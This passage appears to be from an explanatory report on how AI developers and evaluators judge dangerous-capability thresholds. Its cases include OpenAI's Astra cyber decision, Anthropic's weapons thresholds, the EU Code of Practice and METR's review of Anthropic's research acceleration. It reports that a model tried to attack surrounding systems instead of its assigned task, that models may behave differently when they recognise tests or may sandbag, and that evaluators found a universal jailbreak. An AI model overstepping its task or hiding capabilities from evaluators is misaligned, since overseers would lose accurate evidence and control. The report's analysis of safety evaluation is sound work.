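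If the developer is 90% sure of each of the five premises and its doubts are independent, the probability that all five hold is about 59%. This argument alone therefore doesn't justify being 90% sure of the conclusion. The chance of danger may still be lower than 41%, because the conclusion can be true even if a premise is false.

Developers often use a shorter argument, comparing a new model with one they have already judged safe enough. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, calls this a relative assessment. If the new model is consistently weaker on relevant benchmarks, the earlier judgement applies to it too. The report reserves more resource-intensive methods, such as testing for a bottleneck skill or simulating much of an attack, for models that can't be judged safe enough this way.

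Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 5 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research because it scored below Claude Mythos 5 on every automated test of that research. This comparison does not require knowing what any score means outside the test. But it relies on the earlier judgement about Mythos 5 being correct, and a model that is weaker overall may still be stronger at one dangerous task.

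### OpenAI's decision on Astra

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) states that the company "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra has reached the Critical level. OpenAI based this on a few days of internal programming and hacking tests, along with expert assessments. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, restricted the model's network access and monitored its reasoning during training and testing.

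These precautions did not depend on proof that Astra was dangerous. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary. On 1 September, the company concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level.

*Path to Astra* describes the evidence OpenAI gathered in between. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. Because Astra's training data might have included the answers, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google Chrome. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the process it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

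The threshold concerns unknown flaws in well-defended systems, so the benchmarks could not have settled whether Astra reached it. The expert-led tests came much closer to doing so. In one test, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer when the browser opened a file. In another, it combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

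These were successes, so OpenAI did not need a large sample to show that Astra could do such things. But it had to generalise from a browser and an operating system to "many" critical systems. OpenAI also does not report in the post how many attempts the experts made or how much they guided the model. The conclusion is still well supported, because browsers and operating systems are among the most carefully defended software in common use.

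OpenAI had to rely on weaker kinds of evidence when it decided to release Astra. It argued that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk, which is a claim about what users and the model will not manage to do. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests designed to get around its training, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker who made ten independent attempts, each with an 8.5% chance of success, would have a 59% chance of getting past the refusals at least once. OpenAI therefore also relies on filters, account monitoring and limited access to the most advanced cyber functions.

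It also tested whether the models would attack surrounding systems instead of doing an assigned task, as its agents had done at Hugging Face. Sol tried to do this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. Astra's result is encouraging, but a model might recognise a propensity test like this one and may then behave differently than it would in real use.

### Anthropic's decisions on chemical and biological weapons

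Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns help with making known weapons, and CB-2 concerns help with making new ones. In June 2026, Anthropic concluded in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 had CB-1 capabilities but had not crossed CB-2. It called the second finding "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and added that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic reached the same two conclusions for Claude Opus 5 in July.

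The finding on CB-2 rests mainly on human judgement. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence for a later model, Mythos 5.1, and found that most of Anthropic's argument depended on red-teaming, in which experts and non-experts tried to get dangerous help from the model. The model fell short in strategic judgement, in producing expert-level ideas and in matching its confidence to the reliability of its technical advice. The newest automated test for CB-2 that MCNAIR knew of, an RNA sequence design task, was from May.

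OpenAI could run Astra's exploit on a test computer to see whether it worked, but nobody can safely build a new weapon to check a model's design. Anthropic's experts therefore had to judge whether the model's advice was good enough, and their own knowledge limits how well they can recognise a good idea that is new to them. Red-teaming is probably the best evidence available for such a question, but it doesn't produce a success rate from which to calculate an upper bound.

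Anthropic has also changed the wording of its CB-2 threshold. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that the threshold once concerned a model's ability to help moderately resourced teams with expert backing. It now requires a model to be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new wording appears harder to meet, because a model could help such a team a great deal without being able to replace those specialists. It is therefore unclear whether Mythos 5 would have stayed below the original threshold.

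The verdict may have had little practical effect on Mythos 5. According to gentic.news, Anthropic applied protective measures for both thresholds although it found that the model had crossed only one. OpenAI similarly treated doubt as enough reason for precautions with Astra in August.

### The EU's requirements and outside evaluators

European rules address several premises of an inability argument. The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025 as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most advanced models, which could cause large-scale harm.

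Developers who sign the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice agree to evaluate their frontier models with high scientific and technical rigour. The evaluations should measure what they are meant to measure, and their results should be reproducible and hold outside the test. The Code also requires open-ended testing, which may reveal abilities that nobody was looking for.

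Signatories must use elicitation methods at least as good as the state of the art and reduce the risk that a model deceives its evaluators by sandbagging. Their elicitation must match the effort that relevant attackers could make and the conditions in which they expect people to use the model. When they define levels of acceptable risk, they must include a safety margin for weak elicitation and later improvements in the model.

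The Code also requires qualified, independent outside evaluators unless the model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe enough, or the developer searched early and found nobody suitable. In the second case, the developer must account for the extra uncertainty. These duties address most of the weaknesses in an inability argument, but the Code sets no minimum number of tasks or runs, so two developers could both claim rigour with samples of very different sizes.

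An outside evaluator's independence is of limited use without enough access. In spring 2026, AISI tested the hacking ability and the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards for many different requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that all the verified high-severity attacks from its own testers failed against the final version. AISI could not test that version well enough to confirm this.

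AISI could conclude that GPT-5.5 was highly capable and that one version of its safeguards had failed. It could not determine whether the public version was safe. Even a week of testing the final version might have revealed another jailbreak or provided some evidence that the fix worked.

The premises an evaluator can support depend on their access to the model. An evaluator who can fine-tune it can make a better case that elicitation was adequate, and one who can read its reasoning can look for signs of sandbagging. For a report on risks from AI agents in early 2026, METR tested internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and could read their reasoning. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR published but had no editorial control over its report.

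### Evidence from a developer's own records

Later in the year, METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic. It wanted to know how fast the company was improving its models and how much of that speed came from using AI in research. Anthropic's policy calls for extra precautions if AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Ordinary tests of what a model can do alone are a poor guide to this speedup, because people and models do the research together.

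Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October, with the equivalent of two and a half people working full time. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal records on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR accepted free tokens but no payment.

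Its main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR compared how quickly the index rose for Anthropic's models before and after October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the data included several models Anthropic had not released.

| Method | Pace compared with before October 2025 |
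|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR suggests that the figure with all developers may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The starting date can also change the estimate a lot. When Anthropic made a similar estimate in April for Claude Mythos Preview, progress appeared to have sped up by a factor of 1.9 if the change began with Claude Opus 4.5, but by a factor of 4.3 if it began with Opus 4.6. A steeper line on the index means faster research only if each extra point takes about the same amount of work, which is hard to check.

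The cause of the acceleration is even less certain than its size. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible, and it guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate, slightly below Anthropic's threshold. If the pace has tripled, AI alone would have raised it to 2.6 times, well above the threshold. If the pace is 1.3 times the old rate, AI's contribution would be small.

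Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being, on average, about 12 times as productive as without AI. This can be consistent with a doubling of the overall pace. If AI speeds up 55% of the work twelvefold and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job takes half as long. But self-reports are weak evidence, and METR (2026) warns in an update on its studies of programmers that such estimates can be quite unreliable. In its early-2025 study, AI made tasks take 19% longer. In the later study, the same programmers appeared to be faster with AI, although the interval still included zero benefit.

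Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report discloses that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

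Outsiders can therefore rely on METR's account of its own uncertainty, but they can't repeat the reasoning that led from the records to the 80% figure. METR changed its mind several times about what might slow Anthropic down as it received more detailed information, so a reader with much less information should be at least as uncertain.

METR also reviewed an earlier claim by Anthropic, whose public risk report in August said that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which put the best estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed it. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of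 mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Anthropic's public statement may have been true, but it hid how close the estimate was to the threshold. With so much uncertainty, the difference between the estimate of 1.97 and the threshold of 2 has no practical meaning, yet it determined whether the company reported the threshold as crossed.

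McCandlish promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis within weeks, but the company changed its stock-market filings sooner. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, a Romanian article citing Gizmodo, reports that Anthropic warned on 2 November that it might be approaching the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR's publication, it said that the threshold should be considered reached. Anthropic did not have to prove that the pace had already doubled, because the policy also applies when staff expect such an acceleration.

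At the end of the month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. In the same post, he recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Anthropic also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January.

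### Whether decisions should depend on thresholds

A developer that sets a threshold commits itself before it knows which of its products will cross it. Without a threshold, a company with a finished model and impatient customers could find a reason to call the latest result acceptable. A threshold also gives outsiders a specific claim to check. METR could dispute Anthropic's August finding because Anthropic had said in advance what degree of acceleration would cross the threshold.

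Critics reply that the tests are too immature to support such definite claims. LessWrong user wunan relays the complaint that an Anthropic system card ruled out very little because all its tests of AI research were close to saturation. gentic.news argues that thresholds bias developers towards concluding "not crossed", since a model is treated as below the threshold by default when good evidence is lacking. It proposes intermediate warning levels, at which the same lack of evidence would lead to more caution.

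Anthropic has partly accepted the criticism. *Section 2*, an online summary of its tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the version of its policy that Anthropic adopted in February 2026 puts less weight on whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk. This approach suits the evidence better, but it is harder for outsiders to dispute and leaves more to the judgement of a company that wants to sell the model.

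The critics' objections apply mainly to findings that a model is below a threshold. Better tests would hardly have changed OpenAI's conclusion about Astra, because the model's exploits worked. The case for a threshold is therefore strongest when precautions follow if a model crosses it or if a crossing can't be ruled out, and much weaker when a developer treats a finding of "not crossed" as permission to relax precautions.

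A government should ask a developer for more than the verdict, such as the developer's best estimate and range, the number of tasks and runs, and the result that would have changed its decision. Governments may also be able to compel disclosure where the public can't. thezvi has urged the United States Congress to subpoena Anthropic for METR's full report of about 100 pages. This would let legislators or their advisers examine the evidence that the company removed.
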